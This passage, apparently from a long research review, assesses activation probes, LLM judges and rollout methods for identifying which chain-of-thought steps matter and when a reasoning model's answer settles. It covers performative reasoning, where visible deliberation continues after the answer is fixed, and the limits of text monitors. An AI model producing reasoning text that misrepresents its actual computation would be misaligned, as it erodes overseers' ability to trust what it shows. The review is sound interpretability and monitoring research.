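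They also checked whether the probe relied on simple features of the text. For each step, they recorded its relative position in the trace, its length, its numbers and arithmetic symbols, its similarity to the question and to earlier steps, and whether it contained stock phrases such as "let me think" or "double check". Each feature correlated only weakly with the probe's predictions. A linear regression on all the features beat chance but did substantially worse than the probe.

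This makes it unlikely that the probe is just detecting long or late steps. It is weaker evidence against the probe using a combination of features or a feature with a nonlinear effect. For example, if important steps were concentrated in the middle of the prefix, the correlation with position could be close to zero even though position was informative.

A model's activations contain information about a step's position. Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, trained linear probes to predict a step's number from Llama 3.1 8B's activations just before that step. When the model had to number its steps, the probes identified the first step with over 99% accuracy at every layer. On answers the model could format freely, the same probes reached 83% to 93% at their best layers, compared with 59% for probes trained on shuffled step numbers. The solutions had about five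 steps, so position may be harder to recover from a trace of a hundred sentences.

Another check trained probes on the activations of an untrained model with the same architecture but random weights. These probes did worse than probes on the trained model, but still beat chance. An untrained model has learned nothing about reasoning, and its activations are just a scrambled encoding of the words in the step and the text before it. Some of the original probe's accuracy must therefore come from information that any such encoding would preserve. The gap in accuracy between probes on the trained and untrained models is a better measure of what the trained model contributes than the gap between the probe's 80% accuracy and the 50% expected by chance.

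Nikankin and colleagues also trained separate probes on each layer, using the first, middle or last token of a step or the average over all its tokens. Every layer gave similar accuracy, and none matched the full probe. They conclude that information about a step's importance is spread across layers and positions. The layers seem to carry mostly the same information, since a probe on the second-to-last layer alone scored 76.6% to 81.3% on HARP, only 1 to 5 points below the full probe.

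The lack of a trend is a little surprising, because if a model worked out a step's importance over many layers, it should be easier to detect in later ones. Sun and colleagues found this pattern for the numbers of the third to fifth steps. Similar accuracy at every layer fits better with a signal made of simpler cues, although it doesn't prove that. Nikankin and colleagues also tried translating the weights of a linear probe into words from the model's vocabulary, a common way to interpret a direction in activation space, and found nothing meaningful.

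### How much the accuracy figures cover

The biggest uncertainty is that splitting the data by step may have let the probe train on other steps from the test traces. If so, about four-fifths of a trace's labelled steps went into training and the rest into the test.

This could matter a good deal, because traces differ widely in how many of their steps are removable. For GPT-OSS-20B on HARP, the removable share of the prefix averaged 38%, with a standard deviation of 27 points. If 70% of the labelled steps were important in half the traces and 30% in the other half, a probe that detected only which trace a step came from would score 70% by predicting that trace's more common label. The random-label control could not reveal this, because assigning labels to steps at random removes the systematic differences between traces.

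Leaving out the steps of middling importance, about 40% of the prefix for GPT-OSS-20B on HARP, should also make the task easier. If the probe could only guess on those steps, its accuracy over the whole prefix would be about 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68%. But the random-order control suggests that the actual drop in accuracy is smaller. That search has no first stage to separate out clearly removable steps, so its removable labels must come from steps it deleted one at a time, which should include many of the middling ones. The probes still scored about as well on HARP.

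Other errors in the labels may make the probe's score somewhat too low. The search accepts a deletion if at least four of five answers are correct, so it will accept one that lowers the true success rate to 60% about one time in three, and reject one that leaves it at 90% about one time in twelve. Even a perfect predictor of the true effect would therefore disagree with some of the labels.

Filtering the traces affects how widely the result applies. The smallest DeepSeek model did not finish reasoning within the 8,000-token limit on 2,134 of its 4,886 HARP problems, so the filtering removed the longest traces. Nikankin and colleagues also kept only traces with correct answers, so the probe cannot have scored well by detecting whether the model would succeed. But they therefore did not test the probe on failed reasoning, where someone checking a model would often most want to know which step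 mattered. All the problems were mathematical, which they list as a limitation.

Accuracy on a balanced test set also doesn't show how many of the probe's flags would be false alarms in ordinary use. In an average HARP trace from GPT-OSS-20B, about 14 of 96 steps are in the core. If the probe were right 80% of the time on both kinds of step, it would flag about 11 of the 14 core steps and 16 of the other 82, so only about 40% of the flagged steps would be important. That is still nearly three times the rate from picking steps at random. The probe could therefore be useful for choosing which steps to examine with rollouts, but it wouldn't reliably identify the important steps on its own.

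### Responses to altered steps

A step may also count as important if putting an error into it changes the model's answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, trained probes on this kind of label, mainly with Gemma-2-9B-IT, which is not a reasoning model but a chat model that writes out its steps when asked.

Jia and Mu took questions that the model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They altered one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. For example, a step that adds 3 apples to 5 and gets 8 might become one that adds 7 to 5 and gets 12. The model can then carry on with 8 as if nothing had happened, which they call silent bypass, point out the mistake and correct it, or continue from 12 to a wrong answer, which they call error propagation. On questions without numbers, the altered step might instead assert a wrong answer or rule out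 the right one.

Task difficulty had a large effect on the outcome:

| Dataset | Accuracy without alteration | Silent bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

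On easy arithmetic, the model nearly always reached the right answer whatever the altered step contained. The datasets differ in more than difficulty, so Jia and Mu put more weight on a comparison within MMLU, where every question has four options and they used the same five types of alteration. Error propagation there ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology, which is easy for the model, to 53.7% in global facts. In their regression, difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of alteration for 0.8%. This seems to understate the effect of alteration type, since on one set of hard arithmetic problems, altered numbers led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time and misleading text only 18.6%.

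Jia and Mu recorded activations at three tokens, one before the alteration, one at it and one after it. In each layer this gives 3 × 3,584 = 10,752 numbers, which they compressed to 128 before training a linear probe and an MLP. They kept all continuations of the same question on the same side of each split. The best linear probe distinguished silent bypass from the other two outcomes with 79.4% accuracy, using layer 10. The best MLP detected error propagation with 86.2% accuracy, using layer 28, and another MLP distinguished all three outcomes with 75.3% accuracy. Each figure is the best of 42 layers, so it is probably slightly too high.

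When Jia and Mu allowed continuations of the same question into both the training and test sets, accuracy changed by less than 2 points. This somewhat eases the doubt about the removal probes, but the tasks are different. A removal probe could be trained on dozens of labelled steps from one trace, while Jia and Mu made at most 15 altered versions of a question.

The accuracies are less impressive when compared with simple guesses. In the main sample of 2,000 continuations, 67% were silent bypass, so always guessing bypass would score 67%. Always guessing "no error propagation" would score at least as much on the other task. The sample also contained too many GSM8K problems because of the order of the data file. If about half the sample came from GSM8K, we would expect a bypass rate of 67%. In that case, guessing "bypass" for every GSM8K problem and "no bypass" for everything else would be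 right about 76% to 79% of the time. The bypass probe could therefore have got most of its accuracy by recognising the kind of problem.

Jia and Mu repeated the test on a sample with the three outcomes in their overall proportions. On that sample, the probes beat a constant guess by 13 to 29 points, depending on the task. If the datasets were also in proportion, the rule based on GSM8K would beat a constant guess by only about 9 points on bypass. So the probes seem to detect something more specific than the dataset, though not as much as the original accuracy suggests.

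The labels caused a larger problem. Jia and Mu first sorted the continuations with a keyword rule that treated words such as "wait" and "actually" as signs of self-correction. A three-way probe trained on these labels scored 99.9%. But some of the inserted errors contained the same keywords, so the labels partly reflected which type of alteration the researchers had used, which a probe can easily detect from the activations at the altered step. When Jia and Mu replaced the rule with a language model that read each continuation, the same probe on the same activations scored 75.0%.

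Even the new labels for bypass and self-correction are unstable. Across four versions of the judging instructions, the share of recovered answers classified as bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. When Jia and Mu compared the bypass probe with 198 human labels, it was right 66.7% of the time, while always guessing bypass would have been right 60.6% of the time. The difference is 12 continuations, too few to be confident that the probe did better. Labels for error propagation are much more reliable, because they depend mainly on whether the final answer is wrong. Two human annotators agreed on them in all 500 cases, and their judgement matched the original labels 96.2% of the time. The 86.2% figure is therefore the more trustworthy of the two.

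Jia and Mu also tested a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, but altered only the numbered steps it writes after its thinking ends. The model could presumably still use its unaltered thinking. Errors propagated in only 2.7% to 16.8% of cases, depending on the dataset. The probe for error propagation scored 89.4%, but with propagation so rare, always guessing that an error would not propagate might have scored about as well. Their results are therefore mostly about how a chat model treats errors in a short chain of thought, and provide little evidence about which steps matter in a long reasoning trace.

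### Resampling labels

*Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?*, presented at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, describes probes trained to predict resampling importance. Its abstract calls their accuracy "reliable" but gives no figures, so they can't be compared with the removal probes. Scalena and colleagues use another measure of importance, based on forced answers.

Resampling importance is probably harder to predict than a removal label because it depends on what the model would have written in place of the step as well as on the step itself. Noise in the rollouts also limits any probe's measured performance. For example, sampling error can have a standard deviation of 0.07 with 100 rollouts on each side of the comparison. If the true changes in the probability of an answer have a standard deviation of 0.05 across steps, even a probe that predicted every true change exactly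 would correlate at only about 0.58 with the measured changes.

Large changes are also rare. Du and colleagues found that about 2% of Qwen3-1.7B's steps were consequential with thinking mode off. Given 1,000 steps, a probe that correctly classified 80% of consequential steps and 80% of the others would flag 16 of the 20 consequential steps, along with 196 of the other 980. Only about one flagged step in thirteen would be consequential. At their 0.5% rate with thinking mode on, it would be about one in fifty. Accuracy on a balanced test set would therefore be a poor guide to how useful such a probe would be for monitoring. A better measure would be the proportion of flagged steps that are consequential when such steps occur at their natural frequency.

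If a probe can predict resampling importance from activations, the activations contain information related to that measure, but the information may concern the type of problem, the wording of a step or a quirk of the labelling method. According to the abstract, successful prediction would also mean that the measure probably reflects a real property of the model's computation and not an artifact of measurement, but Jia and Mu's keyword labels are a counterexample. Their probe predicted those labels almost perfectly, and much of what it predicted was an artifact. A more convincing test would be to train a probe on one measure of importance and check whether its scores also predict another measure on new traces.

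## What the written text reveals, and what activations add

In the geometry example from Du and colleagues, two self-checking remarks read alike, but only the second changed the model's likely answer. A reader with the whole trace has more evidence than the two remarks alone, because the text after the second shows the model finding its mistake. A fair test of what the text reveals therefore has to include the context around each remark.

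### Judges and critics

Du and colleagues ran such a test with four language models of 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters. They used the models as LLM judges, which rate steps without being trained for the task. Each judge received the question, the correct answer, the full response and one step quoted from it, and rated the step's advantage (the change it caused in the probability of the final answer) from −1 to 1. They also fine-tuned the same four models into critics, using rollout results from five sets of mathematics problems. A critic estimates the probability of reaching the trace's answer after each step, and the difference between neighbouring estimates is the step's score.

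The traces came from Qwen3-1.7B with thinking mode off. About 2% of their steps were consequential, so a judge that called every step unimportant would be right about 98% of the time. Du and colleagues therefore used the area under the precision-recall curve. Ranking steps at random scores about 0.02 on this measure, which equals the share of consequential steps. Noise in the rollouts used to label the steps makes a score of 1 unrealistic. To estimate the best realistic score, they split each step's rollouts in half, ranked the steps using one half and labeled them using the other. This gave a noise ceiling of about 0.6.

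The judges scored far lower. On held-out responses from the five training datasets, their scores rose from 0.021 for the smallest model to 0.065 for the best, Qwen3.6-27B. On AMC 23, a competition set that the critics had not trained on, they rose from 0.027 to 0.080. The wording of the task also mattered. When the judges estimated the probability of the final answer at each step and the researchers subtracted one estimate from the next, judges of every size scored at about chance level. Small errors in two estimates can easily be larger than the difference between them.

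Fine-tuning helped a lot, but mainly on responses that ended in a wrong answer. The ranges in the table cover the four critics:

| Measure | Incorrect responses | Noise ceiling | Correct responses | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under precision-recall curve, both test sets | 0.18–0.32 | about 0.6 | 0.065–0.10 | 0.51–0.64 |
| Precision in the top 0.5% of steps, held-out responses | 0.55–0.60 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.08–0.16 | 0.72 |
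| Precision in the top 0.5% of steps, AMC 23 | 0.55–0.72 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.18–0.29 | 0.56 |

On incorrect responses, the critics' most confident choices were about as reliable as a second set of rollouts. This reliability may not require much understanding of the reasoning. Du and colleagues point out that the consequential step in an incorrect response is often the one that states the final answer, which is easy to recognise. The critic can also detect that this answer is wrong, because its prompt includes the correct one.

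The gap between correct and incorrect responses also depends on how success is defined. The figures above are for self-advantage, which measures movement towards whatever answer the trace gave. When Du and colleagues measured movement towards the correct answer, the critics did at least as well on correct responses as on incorrect ones, relative to chance. The critics' overall scores were lower, at 0.028 to 0.092 against a ceiling of 0.60. There is therefore good evidence that critics miss most of what rollouts can detect, but it is less clear that correct responses are especially hard for them to read.

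The experiment gave similar results when repeated on traces from Qwen3-8B. Consequential steps were rarer with thinking mode on, and in that mode critics for Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.037 to 0.066 on the competition set they had trained on, against a ceiling of about 0.3.

A critic built on the 1.7-billion-parameter model predicted self-advantage about as well as one built on the 27-billion-parameter model. Du and colleagues suggest that the text may contain little usable information about a step's advantage, since a more capable model would otherwise find more of it. But the Qwen3-1.7B data contained only about 2,400 consequential steps, and a difference between the critics might have appeared with a larger training set.

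### Text classifiers and activation probes

Du and colleagues did not train a probe on the activations of the model that wrote the traces, so their results do not show whether one would do better. Nikankin and colleagues compared text and activations directly, using removal labels. They had Gemini-2.5-Pro classify 1,500 steps from the text for each model and dataset, half of them removable. It was right at most about 60% of the time, whether it saw the step alone or marked within the trace. The activation probes scored at least 80%.

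This comparison favours the probe because it was trained on a large set of labelled steps, while Gemini had seen none. Gemini's prompt also used a slightly different criterion from the labels. It defined a sentence as essential if a later sentence would lose its logical basis without it, but the labels depend on whether the model can still answer after losing that sentence and many others. For example, the removal search discarded a sentence deriving that x is at least (3 + √33)/2, which a reader following Gemini's instructions would probably keep. The result is good evidence against using an untrained judge to find removable steps, but weak evidence about what the text contains.

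Trained text classifiers make a fairer comparison. Nikankin and colleagues tried three:

- TF-IDF, which represents a step by the words and short phrases in it and gives rarer ones more weight.
- A sentence-embedding model, which turns the step into a vector that reflects its general meaning.
- ModernBERT, a language model that they fine-tuned to predict importance, with and without the surrounding context.

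All three did moderately well but scored lower than the activation probe, and ModernBERT did better with context than without. But ModernBERT is smaller than any of the models that wrote the traces and was not built for mathematical reasoning, so it may have scored lower because it is worse at interpreting the text.

The researchers also ran each step through the reasoning model on its own, without the question or the earlier steps, and trained the standard probe on the resulting activations:

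| Model | HARP, step alone | Gain from context | MATH-500, step alone | Gain from context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.9% | 11.1 points | 75.6% | 8.2 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 56.7% | 23.9 points | 57.6% | 22.9 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 57.3% | 25.2 points | 60.3% | 23.2 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | 72.7% | 9.8 points | 61.5% | 19.0 points |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 70.5% | 11.1 points | 72.3% | 10.5 points |

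It makes sense that context helps, because a line such as "So 4x = 16y − 25" might be a new result or a repetition, and only the earlier text shows which. But context also makes it easier to recognise which trace a step came from, which is seldom clear from a short sentence alone. This could help a probe that had trained on other steps from that trace, so it could explain some of the gain in the table.

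The lowest figures are also a little suspicious. On HARP, all ten probe designs, from a simple weighted sum to a network with 4,096 intermediate units, scored between 56.7% and 56.9% without context for the smallest DeepSeek model. The same designs scored 71.0% to 72.9% for the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The smaller model's sentences probably weren't that much less informative, so the problem may lie in how its activations represent a sentence with nothing before it.

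The experiment shows that a step's importance depends on what came before it, which is a reason to distrust methods that classify sentences one at a time. But that context is also text, so the experiment doesn't show that the activations contain something the full text lacks.

Research on other targets shows how much the choice of text baseline matters. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares a TF-IDF baseline with probes for predicting whether a model will decide to intervene. The probes were only modestly better before the model had reasoned, but much better afterwards. But the baseline seems to have used only the prompt, so the later gain could come from information the model had written in its reasoning.

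*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) gives the probe and the text baseline the same input, the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the response, and uses each to predict whether the answer will be correct. The baseline, TF-IDF, uses word counts and reached an AUROC of 0.641. The probe beat it by 0.118, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.032 to 0.206. But a fine-tuned language model predicted better from the text than TF-IDF did, and across different questions the probe did not beat every text-only method. So a probe that beats word counts may still have no advantage over a stronger text-only method.

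### Whether activations contain more information

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that activations contain more information than tokens for identifying important steps. In the usual mathematical sense of "information", this can't be right. The information that X gives about Y is

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. Let Y be a step's label, S the text up to the end of the step, and h the activations at the step. The model's weights are fixed, so h is a function of S. A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, states that computing something from S cannot add information about Y:

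I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; S)

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) proved that the vectors BERT computes from a sentence cannot provide more information about its grammar than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce the same vectors, which they consider a mild assumption, the vectors provide as much information as the sentence. Averaging the vectors over a step's tokens, as the importance probe does, can lose information but cannot add any.

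Running the finished text back through the model was enough to recover the activations that Nikankin and colleagues used. The model had no record of its reasoning beyond what the text and weights could reproduce.

The text and the model also determine how important a step is. A rollout experiment uses only the text and the model, and with enough rollouts it can estimate a step's advantage to any desired precision. So when a judge fails to identify an important step, it is because the judge has not worked out what the model would do with the text, not because the text is missing information. Activations may help because they are intermediate results of applying the model's weights to the text.

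Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the field needed a formal definition of how easy information is to extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer one. They first choose a set V of predictors that the observer is allowed to use, such as all linear classifiers or all small neural networks. The remaining uncertainty is then the lowest average error that any predictor in the set can achieve:

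H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of E[−log f(Y | X)]

Here f(Y | X) is the probability that the predictor gives to the true label after seeing X. Usable information is the improvement over the best prediction without X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V includes every possible predictor, this is the same as the ordinary definition. With a smaller set, computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Anyone with the public key and unlimited computing power could recover the original, so the two versions contain the same information in the ordinary sense. But an ordinary language-processing program can learn almost nothing from the encrypted version and a good deal from the original, so decrypting the message makes its information usable.

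The probe results can be roughly converted into bits. With equal numbers of removable and important steps, the initial uncertainty is one bit per step. A probe that is right 80% of the time, and always gives its answer a probability of 80%, leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty and so extracts 0.28 bits. The same calculation gives 0.03 bits for a judge that is right 60% of the time, so the difference between them is larger than the percentages might suggest.

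Nikankin and colleagues provide good evidence that a small neural network can extract more information about removal labels from activations than from word counts or sentence embeddings, because they used the same kind of classifier on each. The comparison with Gemini changes both the predictor and the input, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the input. If a predictor may run the reasoning model on the text and then apply the probe, the text has at least as much usable information as the activations.

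*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also describes a conditional version of the measure, which is how much one source adds when another is already available. To apply it to importance, one would train the best available text reader, give it the activations as well, and measure how much its predictions improve. Neither Nikankin and colleagues nor Du and colleagues report this experiment.

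The smallest critic is close to being a probe. It is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3-1.7B, the model that wrote the traces, and it reads the text but predicts from its own last hidden state. It still fell well short of the noise ceiling. However, fine-tuning changed its weights, and it read each trace inside a grading prompt rather than as part of its own reasoning, so a probe on the original activations might do better or worse.

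### Reading one model's trace with another

If the activations are useful because they reflect how a particular model will use a step, another model's activations should be less useful. *Masked by Consensus* (2026), which studies probes for answer correctness, gives a convenient way to write this down:

h ≈ z_public ⊕ z_private

The symbol ⊕ means that the activations combine a public part and a private part. The public part contains features of the input that any model could pick up, such as the subject of a question, while the private part contains states specific to one model, such as whether it recalled a fact. A probe on another model's activations can use only the public part.

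Nikankin and colleagues ran this test for importance. They passed each model's traces through every other model and trained new probes on the second model's activations, but kept the labels from the model that wrote the trace. These probes were about as accurate as probes on the writing model's own activations. Results were weaker with an untrained network, which suggests that the second model's training mattered.

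The researchers conclude that importance is a fairly universal concept that different models represent. The result also fits a simpler explanation, which is that the text itself contains the information. The second model did not write the trace and saw only the text, so whatever its probe detected must have been available to a capable reader. For removal labels, then, there is little sign of a signal that only the writing model has.

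A smaller private signal could still exist. Different models may rely on mostly the same steps, since any model probably needs a calculation that appears only once. Private information would matter most for the steps where they differ. The cross-model experiment used only labels from the model that wrote the trace. A test for private information would need to run the removal search on the same trace with two models and check whether each model's activations better predict its own labels.

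The result also makes probes useful in somewhat more cases. Someone without access to a model's activations could run its traces through an open model and train a probe on the open model's activations. They would still need the full chain of thought, and a way to make the original model answer from edited traces to get the labels.

In a second experiment, Nikankin and colleagues tested whether different models represent importance in the same way. They applied a probe trained on one model to a second model's activations. Because the two models' activations have different dimensions, the researchers first trained a linear map from one to the other, using the second-to-last layer. Each probe was about 77% to 83% accurate on its own model's activations from this layer, but only 50% to 70% accurate on activations mapped from another model. Transfer worked best between the three DeepSeek models,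 at 65% to 70%, while the GPT-OSS probe scored no more than 55% on any other model's activations.

This is consistent with the first experiment, in which a new probe could learn to use the relevant features wherever the second model represented them. Here the old probe could use them only if they were in the same place. The drop could mean that the models represent importance differently, but Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that the linear map may have lost the features the probe needed.

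Mapped and true activations had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.98, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. This is weak evidence that the map preserves the differences between steps. Suppose every activation vector is the sum of a shared part of length 10 and a step-specific part of length 2, at right angles to each other. A map that reproduced only the shared part would lose everything that distinguishes one step from another, but its cosine similarity would still be 10/√104, or about 0.98.

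As the paper describes the procedure, each probe trained on one model's traces and then classified steps from another's, so the traces seem to have changed along with the activations. The models write quite differently. In the printed examples, GPT-OSS writes clipped notes such as "Compute products", while the DeepSeek model works through the problem in full sentences. The better transfer within the DeepSeek family might therefore reflect a similar writing style. This may also be the only test in the paper where a probe could not have trained on other steps from the traces it was scoring, so part of the fall in accuracy could come from losing that advantage.

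A simple control would help to separate these explanations. The researchers could run the second model's traces through the first model and apply the first model's probe without the map. If accuracy stayed near 80%, the map or a real difference in representation would have caused the drop. If it fell to 60%, the probe would have failed to generalise to new traces.

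## Detecting when the answer is already settled

The importance probes described above score one step at a time. Another kind of probe predicts the model's final answer from its activations at successive points in a trace. If the prediction stops changing, the steps after that point probably don't affect the answer. The ARENA project on legal cases tried a version of this method, using probes for the verdict the model was leaning toward.

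Knowing that the answer settles at step 3 is a reason to discount steps 4 to 6, but it doesn't show which of the earlier steps mattered. Suppose that in the bicycle problem the model writes "A paper route is usually a morning job" between steps 1 and 2. The answer is still open, because the model has not yet worked out that Chandler needs 400 dollars, but deleting the sentence would change nothing. A probe that tracks the answer would find no answer before or after the sentence. It would also find none before or after step 1, the plan to add up the gifts, although that step has the highest advantage in the trace.

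### Easy and hard questions

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) compares three ways of predicting a model's final answer from an unfinished trace. It tests them on DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B, using four-option questions from MMLU and GPQA-Diamond. The MMLU questions mostly test recall, while the GPQA-Diamond questions are graduate-level science problems that tend to need several steps of reasoning.

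The first method was an attention probe, trained on MMLU traces cut off at random points to predict the option the model eventually chose. The best probe for DeepSeek-R1 was right 88.0% of the time, averaged over all positions in held-out MMLU traces. A linear probe reading one token at a time was right 31.9% of the time, little better than guessing, which suggests the answer is readable at some tokens and not at others. Without further training, the attention probes scored 67.8% on GPQA-Diamond for DeepSeek-R1 and 50.7% for GPT-OSS.

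The second method was a forced answer. In the third, a text monitor (Gemini-2.5-Flash) read the trace so far and named the option the model seemed likely to choose, or answered "N/A" if the text didn't indicate one.

On MMLU, the probes and forced answers were well above chance from the start of the trace, and the monitor caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the average difference between the rates at which the probe and the monitor improved. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the gap between benchmarks was smaller, with 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

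Reasoning has been called "performative" when the model keeps deliberating in writing after its activations already indicate a confident answer. In one MMLU trace, about the meaning of "New World Order", a probe on the model's activations was over 90% confident before the reasoning began. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

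The monitor's delay is partly due to its instructions. The researchers told it not to solve the question and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess, so it measures when the text reveals a preference, not when a reader could first predict the answer. A capable reader could answer many MMLU questions without seeing the trace, and would usually predict the model's choice correctly because the model is usually right. Testing the probe separately on questions the model gets wrong would help, because a reader can't predict a wrong answer by knowing the correct one.

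### Backtracking and changes of answer

If a model writes "wait" when its answer is already settled, the word is a poor sign of real doubt. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark the steps where a model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. These traces had 0.020 marked steps per reasoning step, compared with 0.045 in the others. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096.

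According to the paper's abstract, such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction. That claim is too strong, because they were still about half as common in the traces where the probe was confident throughout. The two groups also contain different questions, and a hard question could make the model both less certain and more likely to backtrack, even if its answer did not change when it backtracked.

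Within a trace, the link between reconsidering and probe shifts was less clear. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a large probe shift as in stretches without one, but this did not hold on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-OSS showed different patterns, and the results changed with the length of the window. So a "wait" is some evidence that the model was uncertain during the response, but weak evidence that its answer was changing at that step.

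### Stopping at high confidence

The same probes can save computation by ending a trace early. The abstract of *Reasoning Theater* reports savings of up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. Goodfire, the company where most of the researchers work, gives a maximum of 68% in its summary of the paper, based on stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe is 95% confident. A lower threshold stops the trace sooner, which is presumably how the saving reaches 80%.

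| Measure | Questions | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens saved | MMLU | 67.7% | 61.3% |
| Tokens saved | GPQA-Diamond | 33.4% | 26.1% |
| Accuracy, as a share of the full trace's | MMLU | 96.7% | 94.9% |
| Accuracy, as a share of the full trace's | GPQA-Diamond | 100.8% | 98.2% |

Keeping 96.7% of the original accuracy can still mean noticeably more mistakes. A model that normally answers 90 of 100 questions correctly would answer 87 correctly, so its errors would rise from 10 to 13.

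In one of the paper's examples, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a line of Python 3 code would print. It first applied the rules of Python 2, and the probe reached 90% confidence in the option those rules gave. At step 38 the model accounted for the difference between the two versions and changed its answer. Stopping at 90% confidence would have left it with the wrong answer.

### The commitment boundary

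Scalena and colleagues tried to find the exact sentence at which the answer settles. They forced an answer after every sentence. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the first token of this answer. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in p:

i* = the i that maximises pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

In the invented figures for the bicycle trace, the boundary is step 3, where the probability jumps from 0.20 to 0.95. Real traces often have a similarly clear jump. For GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

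The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the tokens for Gemma-4-26B and 43% to 68% for GPT-OSS-20B, depending on the dataset. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model family matters more than difficulty, whereas Boppana and colleagues emphasise difficulty. The choice of traces may explain some of this disagreement, because Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace whose question the model could answer correctly without reasoning. That removed the easy questions where *Reasoning Theater* found the most performative text.

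Before the boundary, some traces contain a "mid-guess", a confident forced answer that the model later abandons. On MATH-500, GPT-OSS-20B's traces with mid-guesses averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those that went straight to the final answer. Sentences opened with words such as "wait" and "but" about as often after the boundary as before it. This fits the mixed results on timing in *Reasoning Theater*.

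Scalena and colleagues tested the boundary by altering numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's traces on AIME problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary and removed the rest of the trace, the model kept its original answer 61% of the time. When they left the first part intact and changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, it kept its answer 95% of the time. When they changed 50% of the numbers instead, the rates were 27% and 72%.

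The comparison favours the later text, because the model could still read an intact copy of the reasoning that led to the answer. Altering the early numbers while keeping the later text would be fairer. If changing half the later numbers alters the answer in 28% of runs, the model evidently still reads that text when it answers. Errors in the later steps can therefore do harm, even if those steps add nothing when they are correct.

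### Finding the boundary with a probe

Finding the boundary this way requires forcing an answer after every sentence, so Scalena and colleagues trained attention probes to classify each sentence as having no guess, a mid-guess or the final answer. They trained the probes on MATH-500, splitting the data by question, then applied them unchanged to AIME, GPQA-Diamond and logic puzzles from ZebraLogic. The answer is treated as settled when the probe predicts "final answer" for two sentences in a row.

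| Model | Test data | Detected | Signalled too early | Never signalled | Exactly at the boundary | Tokens saved (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | MATH-500 | 92% | 6% | 0% | 27% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | other three | 69–97% | 3–20% | 0% | 20–23% | 6–35% |
| Gemma-4-26B | MATH-500 | 62% | 16% | 25% | 15% | 55% |
| Gemma-4-26B | other three | 98–99% | 0% | 1–2% | 0–7% | 40–44% |
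| Qwen3-14B | MATH-500 | 98% | 2% | 0% | 4% | 48% |
| Qwen3-14B | other three | 78–98% | 0–21% | 0–2% | 4–25% | 13–55% |

The paper defines detection as a signal within two steps of the boundary, but its other figures don't fit this definition. On MATH-500, Qwen3-14B's probe has a detection rate of 98% and a median delay of 19% of the trace, which is two steps only if the trace has about ten steps. The paper probably counts any signal after the boundary as a detection, however late. If so, a probe that always signalled only at the last sentence would score 100%, so the tokens saved are a better guide than the detection rate. The Gemma result on MATH-500 is also uncertain, because the appendix reports both 95% detection and no misses.

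The abstract reports savings of up to 55%, the highest median in the table, while the conclusion gives 35%, which matches the result for GPT-OSS-20B. The loss of accuracy depends on how many consecutive sentences must be classified as final before the model is stopped. On MATH-500, stopping GPT-OSS-20B at the first such sentence saved 39% of tokens and kept 89% of the full accuracy. Requiring five in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. The probe transferred poorly to ZebraLogic, where accuracy fell from 97% to 86% for a saving of only 6%. The probe still beat cutting every trace at a fixed percentage of its length, so it adapts to individual traces.

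### Comparing activations with the written answer

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for settled answers without training a probe of this kind. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to activations from an earlier layer to get a probability for every possible next token. They counted the model as committed if the correct answer's token had a probability above 0.3. They then checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the text so far, and called a step aligned if both tests gave the same result.

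Across nine models and seven benchmarks, 61.9% of steps were aligned. The rate ranged from 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on ProsQA, a set of planning puzzles, to 91.6% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on MMLU-Pro.

Li and colleagues checked the proxy in three ways:

- The tuned lens, a trained version of the logit lens, gave the same classification at least 99.2% of the time.
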